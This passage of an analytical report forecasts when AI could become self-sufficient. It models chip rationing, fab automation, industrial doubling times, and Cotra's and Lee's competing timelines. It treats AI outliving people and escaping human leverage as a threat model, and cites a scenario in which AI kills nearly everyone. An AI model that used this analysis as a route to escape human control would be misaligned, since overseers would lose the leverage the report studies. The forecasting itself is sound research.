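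But much of the training still happens in person. TSMC pairs each apprentice with a mentor and sends its own experts to suppliers' plants to teach managers and production workers. Inconsistent formats and limited access to the machines' data also make models that predict equipment failures much less reliable, says Youbean Kim of Myongji University in Korea. Samsung has started to address this with a platform that shares live process data with its equipment and parts suppliers, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). Its headline presents unmanned fabs as a way to protect the company from strikes.

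Learning by trial and error is slow when each complete trial takes three months. An AI could save time by testing a few steps at a time, running many experiments in parallel and using simulations. NVIDIA is working with SK hynix on digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of SK hynix's factories, with the aim of fully autonomous operation (NVIDIA, 2026). But a simulation can't reveal an effect nobody has measured, so the AI would still have to make and test real wafers.

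Cotra expects the AI to do the work badly at first, and that might be enough. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, which is about what Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts implies if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including overhead. If 3.3 percent fail each year, the AI has to make 660,000 replacements. A fab that processed 20,000 wafers a month, with room for 30 large processors on each, could make 7.2 million a year if every one worked. It would need a yield of only

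660,000 ÷ 7,200,000 ≈ 9 percent.

Each of the 1,000 steps could then ruin about one chip in 400. If the processors wore out after six years, the required yield would rise to 46 percent. The AI would also need at least one more fab to make memory.

Cotra's replies are therefore fairly convincing for an AI that takes over working fabs with their records intact. It might need several years to restore production, but probably not decades. Lee's argument is stronger when applied to the suppliers, because even an AI with all of TSMC's records would not know how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

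### Living off the chips that already exist

The AI could buy time by rationing its chips. Suppose each chip can run for another *L* years, and the AI runs a share *u* of them at once while keeping the rest switched off. If 2 percent of the remaining stock also goes bad each year, the supply lasts

50 × ln(1 + 0.02*L* ÷ *u*) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range for the life of a GPU, and twelve in case chips last longer.

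| Share of chips running at once | Supply lasts, if chips run for 6 years | Supply lasts, if chips run for 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 years | 11 years |
| Half | 11 years | 20 years |
| A quarter | 20 years | 34 years |
| A tenth | 39 years | 61 years |

With a tenth of 20 million chips, the AI could still run 250,000 copies of a large model at once, if each copy takes eight chips. If Lee is right that restarting the fabs would take decades, the AI might have just enough time to do it.

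The later years in the table are the least certain, because nobody has stored modern AI chips for 40 years. Robots, network switches and solar inverters contain other kinds of chips, which might run out before the AI chips do, and a shortage of any essential kind could stop the whole system. The AI would also have to keep the fabs' air clean and their machines in good condition for as long as it was learning to use them. Rationing helps only an AI that has already passed the earlier stages, because it would also need robots that could maintain themselves and the power supply.

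### Making older and simpler chips

The AI could also settle for chips that don't need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, such as Nvidia's A100 and V100. The table compares them with the newer B200, using Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI calculations.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Power | Number needed to match one B200 | Power needed to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
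| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 watts | 1 | 1,000 watts |
| A100 | 312 | 400 watts | 7 | 2,900 watts |
| V100 | 125 | 300 watts | 18 | 5,400 watts |

A data center with a fixed power supply would therefore lose about 65 percent of its computing capacity if it replaced B200s with A100s, and 81 percent if it replaced them with V100s. That would be a severe loss for a company with competitors, but an AI that only wanted to survive could tolerate it. Even with V100s, the data center would keep about 19 percent of its original capacity, more than the 10 percent required by the earlier forecast question. An AI could lose somewhat less capacity by using the old manufacturing process to make a newer chip design.

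Even older processes, from about 2004, fit roughly a hundredth as many transistors into the same area, and chips made with them might need 20 to 40 times as much electricity for the same work. The same data center would then keep only 2.5 to 5 percent of its computing capacity.

Older lithography machines are simpler and more common, and ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon all make them. But they still need precise lenses, pure wafers and fresh photoresist. Very old fabs also tend to be less automated, and in some, people still carry wafers between machines. With simpler chips, an AI would have fewer things to learn to make, but still a very large number.

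### What would show that machines had reached the chip stage

The chip stage requires machines to make chips from mined materials at least as fast as existing chips fail. A convincing test would last at least three years and cover both memory and processors, with nobody working in the fabs or the suppliers' plants. Machines would also have to build a lithography machine entirely from parts made by other machines, install it and use it to print working chips. The chips could be an old type, as long as they could run the AI and control the robots and factories.

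No company is likely to attempt all of this, but a company could test part of it by sealing a single fab for three months, long enough for wafers to pass through every step. Inspectors could damage a few machines beforehand so that the robots would have to make real repairs.

If the industry would take about eight years to adopt capable robots, in line with SEMI's gap, machines could replace chips without human workers around 2040 on the short robotics timeline and in the mid-2050s on the long one. Capable AI might speed this up by redesigning the equipment for robots, while a few suppliers that resist the change could delay it. An AI that accepted older chips might reach this stage a few years sooner.

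## Calculating how fast a fully automated industry could grow

Once machines could replace their own chips, AI production could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Nobody can measure this speed directly because no factory has copied itself. Evidence from unstaffed factories only suggests a doubling time of one to three years. Another way to estimate it is to use economic statistics on how much equipment industries own and how much they produce with it.

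### Forethought's two quick estimates

In May 2025 Forethought estimated the doubling time in two ways. One compares the value of factories and their equipment with the value they add in a year, meaning their sales minus what they pay for materials and services. For American manufacturing in 2022, this gives

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.67 trillion a year ≈ 2 years.

Forethought's summary prints this ratio upside down and gives the amounts in billions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data confirm that manufacturers added $2.67 trillion. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private business property at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a believable figure for manufacturing. (Five billion dollars would not buy one advanced chip factory.)

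The factories would take two years to make equipment worth as much as their own if the new equipment stood idle. If the new equipment were used immediately, growth would compound and the doubling time would be two years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69), or 1.4 years. If 8 percent of all equipment also wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

The result also depends on the method used to value equipment. Today's prices are a better guide than book value, because machines copying a factory would have to make everything new. Book value is what companies originally paid, minus what they have written off. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* puts the book value of manufacturing corporations' property at only $2.37 trillion at the end of 2025, which would cut the ratio to about ten months.

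Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Labor makes up very roughly half the cost of production, and robots would also cost money. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* data support that share, since manufacturers paid their employees $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47 percent of value added. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than offset the cost of robots, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. It concludes that the first doublings would take about a year or less. The estimated gain from better management is the weakest step, because it comes from comparing the best workers and firms with average ones.

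The other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months.

This is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory's owner normally spreads its cost over ten years, but the robots have to build a second factory within one year, that part of the price rises tenfold. Suppose the factory accounts for $10,000 of the $100,000. The doubling time *T*, in years, then has to satisfy

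*T* = (90,000 + 10,000 × 10 ÷ *T*) ÷ 240,000,

which gives about ten months. If the factory's share is $30,000, the answer is 15 months. Forethought also expects extra costs for building in a hurry and savings from replacing engineers and managers with AI, and again arrives at about a year or less. It puts less weight on this method. One problem is that the calculation values a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall once robots were plentiful.

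### Binder's model of 402 industries

Manufacturing's value added includes shampoo and breakfast cereal, which can't build a factory, and its equipment doesn't include the mines and power stations that factories need. Binder deals with both problems by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder combines the 2017 tables with data on each industry's equipment and buildings, then applies a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann. In simplified form, the model is

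*x* = *Ax* + (*g* + *d*)*Bx*.

- ***x*** is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- ***A*** is a table of what each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the iron ore in a ton of steel.
- ***B*** is a table of the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as the furnace.
- ***d*** is the share of equipment and buildings that wears out each year.
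- ***g*** is the yearly growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

Everything the economy makes goes into other products (*Ax*), replaces worn-out equipment (*dBx*) or adds new equipment (*gBx*). People consume nothing, so *g* is the fastest growth the economy could sustain. Binder uses different rates of wear for different kinds of equipment, but a single *d* makes the equation easier to solve by hand.

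Imagine an economy that makes only materials and machines. Each unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials, and each unit of machines uses up 0.4. Producing one unit of materials a year requires 1.5 units of machines, and producing one unit of machines a year requires 0.5. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. If the economy makes *m* units of materials and *k* units of machines a year, then

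*m* = 0.2*m* + 0.4*k*

*k* = (*g* + 0.1)(1.5*m* + 0.5*k*).

The first equation gives *m* = 0.5*k*. Putting this into the second gives

*k* = (*g* + 0.1) × 1.25*k*,

so *g* + 0.1 is 0.8, and *g* is 0.7. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.7, or about one year. If producing materials took twice as many machines, *g* would fall to 0.4 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years, even though making machines was as easy as before.

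With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find *g*, but the principle is the same. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his article, Binder adds robots and computing as products that every industry needs in place of workers. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he makes the model more realistic. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
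|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labor | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings take six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Roughly half of output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In the article, Binder summarizes these results as output doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure probably leaves out the delays, since the last row of the table gives at least 26 months.

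The article also says that growth would not change significantly if robots and chips cost ten times as much. But in the technical results, the higher cost lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, with plants running day and night and before allowing for mining or delays. Growth would still be fast, but robots that wore out quickly or needed far more computing than expected would slow it noticeably.

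### Why the first doubling takes longer

These doubling times apply to an economy that already makes goods in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output today but would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5 percent to almost 20 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could make this change if people's consumption never fell below its present level.

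Machinery and metals output could double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity would grow most slowly, because power plants take a lot of equipment and the industry is already large. With realistic construction delays, electricity output would double in about four years, then double again in about two more.

AI production might not have to wait for this, because AI uses only about 0.9 percent of the world's electricity. Production could double several times using power that now goes to other users, if the owners of that power sold it or no longer existed.

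Forethought thinks AI-directed human labor might raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. Binder's data suggest this is too optimistic. The growth rates he calculates imply that running every American plant all 168 hours of the week would only about double output from the same equipment. AI could cut waste and improve machines, but a tenfold rise would require many more machines.

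### Would growth speed up?

Binder's basic model assumes that production methods never improve, but Forethought expects them to improve with experience. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Forethought collects estimates of how many doublings it takes for costs to halve: 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. If robots became twice as easy to make, they could multiply twice as fast. Forethought therefore thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

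Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Each doubling then takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 4.4 years instead of the ten years they would take at a constant growth rate. The same growth takes 5.8 years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, and two years if it doubles after every one.

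This can't continue forever, because in the middle case the number of robots would become infinite in less than five years. Forethought suggests that energy would eventually limit growth. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots if they were as efficient as human bodies. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots companies had built by 2025. Extending the learning curves to 100 trillion robots gives doubling times of hours, but Forethought settles on days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 note, and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings on the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

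Fruit flies show that physics allows such speeds, but not that an industry that has to build transformers and chip factories could reach them. Forethought acknowledges that if some kind of equipment improved more slowly than robots, it could limit the growth of the whole industry. The argument also infers speed from cost, but halving the cost of a factory doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes to build.

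Binder examines such delays in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If an industry would grow at a rate *r* without delays, but new equipment takes *τ* years to start working, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × *e*^(−*gτ*).

The table applies this equation to an industry that starts with an *r* of 0.7 and keeps getting cheaper to copy, while new equipment always takes three months to come into use.

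| Cost of copying the industry | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Today's cost | 12 months | 14 months |
| One eighth | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 6 days | 5 weeks |

Learning would also shorten the delay, but some steps can't go much faster. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise its yield. Weekly doubling would therefore require very different technology, such as much smaller machines.

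A more modest speedup requires no new technology. Factories without people could omit offices and driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. With cheap robot labor, some older methods that need more workers and less equipment would be worth using again. Binder estimates that changes like these could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

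### Dollars, chips and missing parts

Binder's tables are in dollars, but an industry copies itself with tons of steel and particular machines. Dollar tables can work well as a substitute. In 1945 Leontief used his to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. Binder also gets similar results from other rich countries' tables, with doubling times between 1.0 year for France and 1.8 for Germany. (He sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.)

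But a table with 402 industries has no separate row for high-precision reducers or extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it can't show a shortage of either. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that domestic industry could make goods the country now imports.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that the problem might not be visible in his tables because they group chips into a larger industry. His reply is more convincing for an economy that needs chips mainly to control robots than for AI production, where chips are the main product. Doubling AI production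 means doubling the whole chip supply chain, including suppliers that aren't listed separately in the tables.

Energy supply could also slow growth. Binder calculates that oil could supply little more than one doubling of the world's equipment and buildings. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage would raise the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays. Binder later agreed with a reader that four hours of storage was far too little. The desert data center described earlier had enough storage for 30 hours.

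### Full automation and the time to get there

The model assumes that machines can do every job. The economists Jones and Tonetti instead model automation as gradual, based on about 70 years of American data. Every task in their model is essential, so the tasks that machines can't yet do hold back the whole economy. Binder's answer is that a few remaining tasks would still allow large growth. That holds for output, but AI would still depend on the people who do those tasks.

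A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown that rapid industrial growth is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair. Binder himself writes that standard forecasts of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen, and that those predictions may be right.

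In Binder's model, an industry with plants running day and night would still double in about 18 months even if equipment took six months to come into use and buildings took two years. But his later estimate of four to eight months leaves out waiting lists for equipment such as transformers and turbines, and assumes that permits take no time. Waiting lists would matter most during the first few years, because they should shrink once the industry has expanded enough.

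Regulation is harder to model. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine arguments against very rapid growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or which physical bottlenecks would appear. Binder expects regulation to slow growth without stopping it, because any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. He considers a few years' delay in adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive. But a few more years could matter a great deal to people trying to keep leverage over AI.

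The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects instead that production can't keep growing faster than what people want to buy. If companies spent all their income on building more factories, it argues, profits would collapse. This is a good reason to doubt that a market economy would double every year for decades. It matters less for self-sufficient AI, which could build power plants and chip factories for its own use.

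A doubling time of one and a half to two years seems a reasonable central estimate for the first doublings after full automation. Waiting lists, regulation or a shortage of one critical part could stretch it to three years or more.

### From a small base to full supply

A short doubling time can turn a small automated industry into a large one surprisingly quickly. If machines alone can supply a share *s* of what AI needs, and their output doubles every *T* years, they can supply all of it after

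*T* × log₂(1 ÷ *s*) years.

| Share supplied at the start | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

The starting share matters less than the doubling time. Cutting the share from 10 percent to 1 percent adds about seven years if output doubles every two years, and lengthening the doubling time from two years to four adds about as much. Binder illustrates this with a simple model in which investors pay for a separate, fully automated economy. If they invest 13 percent of national income each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve, because making up the 130-fold difference in investment takes only about seven doublings.

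The table assumes that AI's needs stay the same. If they doubled every two years while the automated industry doubled every year, each of the times in the first column would be twice as long. If both doubled every year, the automated share would never increase.

People could avoid most of this wait by giving robots jobs in existing mines, power plants and chip factories. The main limit would then be the number of capable robots. On the short robotics timeline, there could be enough for AI's share of today's infrastructure within about three years of the first capable robot. The doubling time matters more for the growth stage, which requires two doublings. If each doubling took one and a half to three years and the first began only after machines could replace chips, AI would reach the growth stage between about 2043 and 2046 on the short timeline and around 2060 on the long one.

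## Comparing the published forecasts

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI years earlier than the short robotics timeline implies, and Lee expects it much later than the long one implies. Hardly anyone else has published a date for it. Most forecasts that seem to be about this milestone are about something easier, such as AI that can do office work or the number of robots in the world.

### Forecasts of self-sufficiency itself

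In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, without giving a probability, and was more likely than not within ten. In her predictions for 2026, published in the same place, she gave it a 2.5 percent chance by the end of the year. With less than a month left, it has almost certainly not happened. She also gave a 5 percent chance that AI would outdo the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year, and she expected self-sufficiency to come mainly through AI of about that level. If that were the only route, her numbers would imply that such an AI had an even chance (2.5 ÷ 5) of becoming self-sufficient by the end of the year.

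She imagined the AI doing this with the roughly 10,000 humanoids that companies were then making, or with other existing machines. Replacing the smallest crew in the earlier count would take about 280,000 robots working at half a person's speed, so the AI would have to redesign the work completely rather than simply substitute robots for the workers.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives Cotra's medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Adequacy has to come before parity, because as long as output would fall to zero without people, losing the machines can't be worse. Her median for adequacy in AI production can therefore be no later than mid-2032, and her median for supremacy can be no earlier than that.

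Parity four years before 2036 can be consistent with the "10-year 50% forecast" she gave Lee, because parity doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose AI lets the industry make ten times as many chips as it could without AI, so that losing the AI would cut output by 90 percent. If losing the people would cut output by 85 percent, AI production would already have passed parity, but the AI might still be unable to replace a worn-out lithography machine.

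The Redwood post gives a median of late 2034 for a harder version of parity that also includes winning wars. The forecast allows for ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out the possibility that governments will deliberately slow AI down.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In his debate with Cotra (Cotra and Lee), he based this partly on Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunches at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he saw them working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance labor and thin profits.

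This comparison is useful because the hardware already worked. But it probably overstates the delay for AI production, because lunch delivery was never going to attract hundreds of billions of dollars a year in spending.

### Scenarios and forecasts of other things

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, has the earliest detailed dates. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Special economic zones then fill with robot factories, and production is on course for a million robots a month by mid-2028. In the worse of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and carries on without them, so it must have reached the growth stage by then. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that AI companies do plan to automate their research first so that they can go faster.

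A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030, three years after a surge in demand began. The scenario reaches that scale in about six months, which would require superintelligence to remove most of the delays they found in building factories and making gears.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, lengthened his timelines during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) then moved his median for AI that can do all of an AI company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The scenario had such an AI in March 2027. If everything else slipped by the same 15 months, robot production would reach a million a month in late 2029 and the AI would outlive people from about 2031. But the revision concerns coding, so it is weak evidence about factories.

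*A 2032 Takeoff Story* is a slower scenario. In it, household robots become as reliable and popular as Waymo's taxis were in 2025 sometime between 2028 and 2030, and robots do some basic physical work by 2032.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give a 75 percent chance that robots alone will have built a house by the end of 2033, and a 60 percent chance that manufacturers will have made more than a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035. Companies made about 97,000 humanoids and four-legged robots in 2025. If all of those counted as general-purpose, output would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for ten years to reach a total of a billion. Factories would have to make nearly 600 million in 2035 alone, about six times the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. Ren and Khoja would also count an engineered nanomaterial that could do as much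 as a billion humanoids, so some of their 60 percent may not depend on robot factories.

Other forecasts cover only the AI. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Ege Erdil argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades, with a median of about 2045 for AI that could do any remote job. He thought AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted, and that adding them would take far more computing power and data. He also doubted that automated researchers could speed up progress much without more chips. If he is right, even the cognitive half of self-sufficiency is about 20 years away. The past year's progress makes that harder to believe, although most of it has been in mathematics and software.

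The heads of two companies have made bolder statements, and both benefit if people believe them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in a June 2025 essay that once people had made the first million humanoids, the robots could run the whole supply chain, from mining to trucks to factories, and build more robots, chip factories and data centers. He gave no date. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, predicted in 2024 that there would be at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040. His schedule for the Model 3 was off by six months, even though Tesla already knew how to make cars.

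| Forecast | Endpoint | Date or probability | Main assumption | Stage on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | Automated AI research soon leads to automated physical work | Growth |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | Same | Probably near chips, but no exact match |
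| Redwood Research, 2026 | Parity in AI production and war | Median late 2034 | No drastic slowdown by governments | Same |
| Lee, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, median 2076, 10–20% never | Physical technology spreads slowly | Growth |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI that outlives people | 2030, in one scenario | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Growth |
| Yamakawa, 2024 | Full independence | More than 100 years | Today's level of technology | Growth |
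| Ren and Khoja, December 2025 | A billion general-purpose robots | 60% by the end of 2035 | AI automates science and engineering | None, since people could still run the factories |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | AI keeps improving on current trends | None, since it covers no physical work |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI for all remote work | Median about 2045 | Progress needs much more computing power and data | None, for the same reason |
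| Altman, June 2025 (interested party) | Robots run the supply chain | No date | People build the first million robots | Growth, but undated |
| Musk, 2024 (interested party) | 10 billion humanoids | By 2040 | Demand and production both grow enormously | None, since it is only a count |

### Where the 40 years between Cotra and Lee come from

Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same thing, so different definitions can't explain the 40 years between their forecasts. The table below divides that gap among four steps. Only some of the numbers are theirs. Cotra's median for parity in AI research is early 2030, and in Planned Obsolescence she expects supremacy within another year, which puts supremacy five years from January 2026. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, and he expects scaling up robots to take 10 to 20 years. The other entries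 are guesses that make each column add up to the right total.

| Step | Cotra | Lee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can direct all the work | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Robots can do all the work | 2 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| Enough robots exist | 2 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| Machines take over the last tasks | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years |
| **Total** | **10 years** | **50 years** | **40 years** |

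The forecasts disagree least about when AI will be clever enough, and recent evidence favors Cotra's. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. But he adds that AI improves fastest where it gets plenty of automatic feedback on whether it is succeeding, as in coding. Redwood Research likewise finds that AI does far better on software tasks it can check easily and cheaply, because it can keep testing and fixing its work, while its judgment improves more slowly.

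Repairing a chip factory gives much less feedback than coding does. A program that fails a test can run again in seconds, but a bad repair may ruin three months of wafers. This is a good reason to expect a longer gap than Cotra does between AI that can do research and robots that can do industrial work. Cotra expects AI to close the gap itself, because she thinks that by the end of an automated research boom it could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from a tiny fraction of the data it needs today. If so, AI would need far fewer attempts, and slow feedback would matter much less.

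About nine years of the difference may come from different assumptions about how many robots are needed. Lee assumes at least 100 million, but AI's own share of today's infrastructure might need only 1.4 million. In the long robotics timeline, that many exist six years after the first capable robot. Lee could accept the lower number without changing his views about robot hands or motors.

Evidence from the chip industry, however, supports Lee's view. Wiblin says the number of machines that print chips is growing by only about 20 percent a year, even during an AI boom. At that rate, it doubles in just under four years. Plenty of robots wouldn't immediately change this, because the firms that make the machines' lenses and lasers would also have to expand.

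Lee thinks companies will have little reason to automate the last tasks, while Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take them over along with everything else. According to Wiblin, the evaluation group METR has a rule of thumb for software tasks of the length at which AI succeeds half the time: AI always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Trying again helps only with the middle third. If physical work is similar, robots that succeed 95 percent of the time on average may be failing at the same few jobs every time, and some of those jobs may be essential.

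Cotra's and Lee's answers differ in the same direction at all four steps because they disagree about how much faster each step would go once AI is much more intelligent than people. Cotra says her forecast depends on large increases in AI's intelligence and on companies automating physical work and software at the same time. Lee treats each step as an engineering problem that takes about as long as such problems usually do.

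### Skipping the robots

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could come from something other than robots. In the debate, she described superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces small, partly biological, self-copying machines. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines like bacteria, which replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

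This route is attractive because it offers closure, meaning that a bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals and needs no gear supplier or lithography machine. Bacteria also copy themselves quickly. NASA's 100-ton lunar factory was supposed to take a year to copy itself, while a single microbe weighing a trillionth of a gram and doubling every two hours would multiply into 100 tons in five and a half days if it never ran out of food or room.

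Microbes can't run an AI model or repair a cable, so the AI would have to design machines that replicate like bacteria but can also compute, generate power or build larger equipment. It would then have to keep control of them as they mutated. Until these machines worked, the AI would still depend on existing data centers. The early research would take place in laboratories that people supply, so people would have some chance to notice and stop it.

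Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where airplanes outperform birds in many ways but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He suspects that the human body is similarly hard to match, since it can work for hours and heal a cut finger, which no steel-and-plastic robot can do. Lee therefore sees the biology that Cotra considers a possible shortcut as a reason robots may take so long.

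Cotra has not published how much of her probability depends on small machines. She says only that it is hard to push the chance of this route down to a very low number. If *r* is the chance that robots make AI self-sufficient by early 2036 and *s* is the chance that small machines do, and the two are independent, an overall chance of 50 percent requires

(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) = 0.5.

If *s* is 5 percent, *r* has to be 47 percent; if *s* is 15 percent, *r* has to be 41 percent; and if *s* is 30 percent, *r* has to be 29 percent. Her remarks seem to imply 10 to 15 percent for small machines, so most of the probability would have to come from robots. Her claim that self-sufficiency is possible by 2031 probably depends much more on small machines. Even on the short robotics timeline, the first capable robot arrives only at the end of that year, so AI would need either a new technology or an extraordinary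 way of using the robots it already had.

The five-stage ladder doesn't fit this route well, because an AI that succeeded with small machines might skip straight from the data-center stage to the growth stage, or reach the growth stage without going through any earlier one.

### Building a forecast from its parts

The simplest way to combine the parts is to list a few possible dates for capable robots and a few possible delays between those robots and the growth stage, then give each combination a probability. Capable AI doesn't need a separate step because robots that can do most industrial work already require it.

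The robot dates in the table below, and their probabilities, come from the earlier estimate. The delays are:

- **5 years.** Better software makes existing robots capable, so a large fleet is ready within a year. Chip companies and their suppliers automate in two more years, as Cotra expects, and industry then doubles twice in two years.
- **12 years.** Factories have to build the fleet, chipmaking takes about eight years to automate, and two doublings take about four.
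- **25 years.** Scaling up takes 15 years and the last tasks take another ten, as in Lee's column above.

| Capable robots arrive | Chance | 5 years later | 12 years later | 25 years later | Not by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2033 (taken as 2031) | 35% | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| 2033 to 2045 (taken as 2039) | 40% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| After 2045 or never (taken as 2050) | 25% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

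The last column covers technical failure, laws against full automation, and companies that never bother to replace their last workers. Each row has its own probabilities because the inputs are correlated. If good robots arrive early because AI is very capable, that AI should also speed up everything after them.

Only one combination, early robots followed by a five-year delay, reaches the growth stage by 2040, so the chance by that date is 0.35 × 0.40 = 14 percent. Two more combinations reach it by 2050, in 2043 and 2044. They add 0.35 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.20, which brings the chance by 2050 to 34 percent. The next table gives the results for these inputs and three other sets.

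| Inputs | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 14% | 34% | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Central estimate without correlation | 9% | 32% | 62% | 81% | 88% |
| Similar to Cotra's views | 53% | 78% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Similar to Lee's views | Under 1% | 1% | 10% | 36% | 80% |

The second row ignores the correlation by using the same average delays for every robot date. This reduces the chance of arrival by 2040 by more than a third and slightly increases the chance by 2070. Correlation makes very early and very late dates more likely, and the early ones matter most to anyone relying on human leverage.

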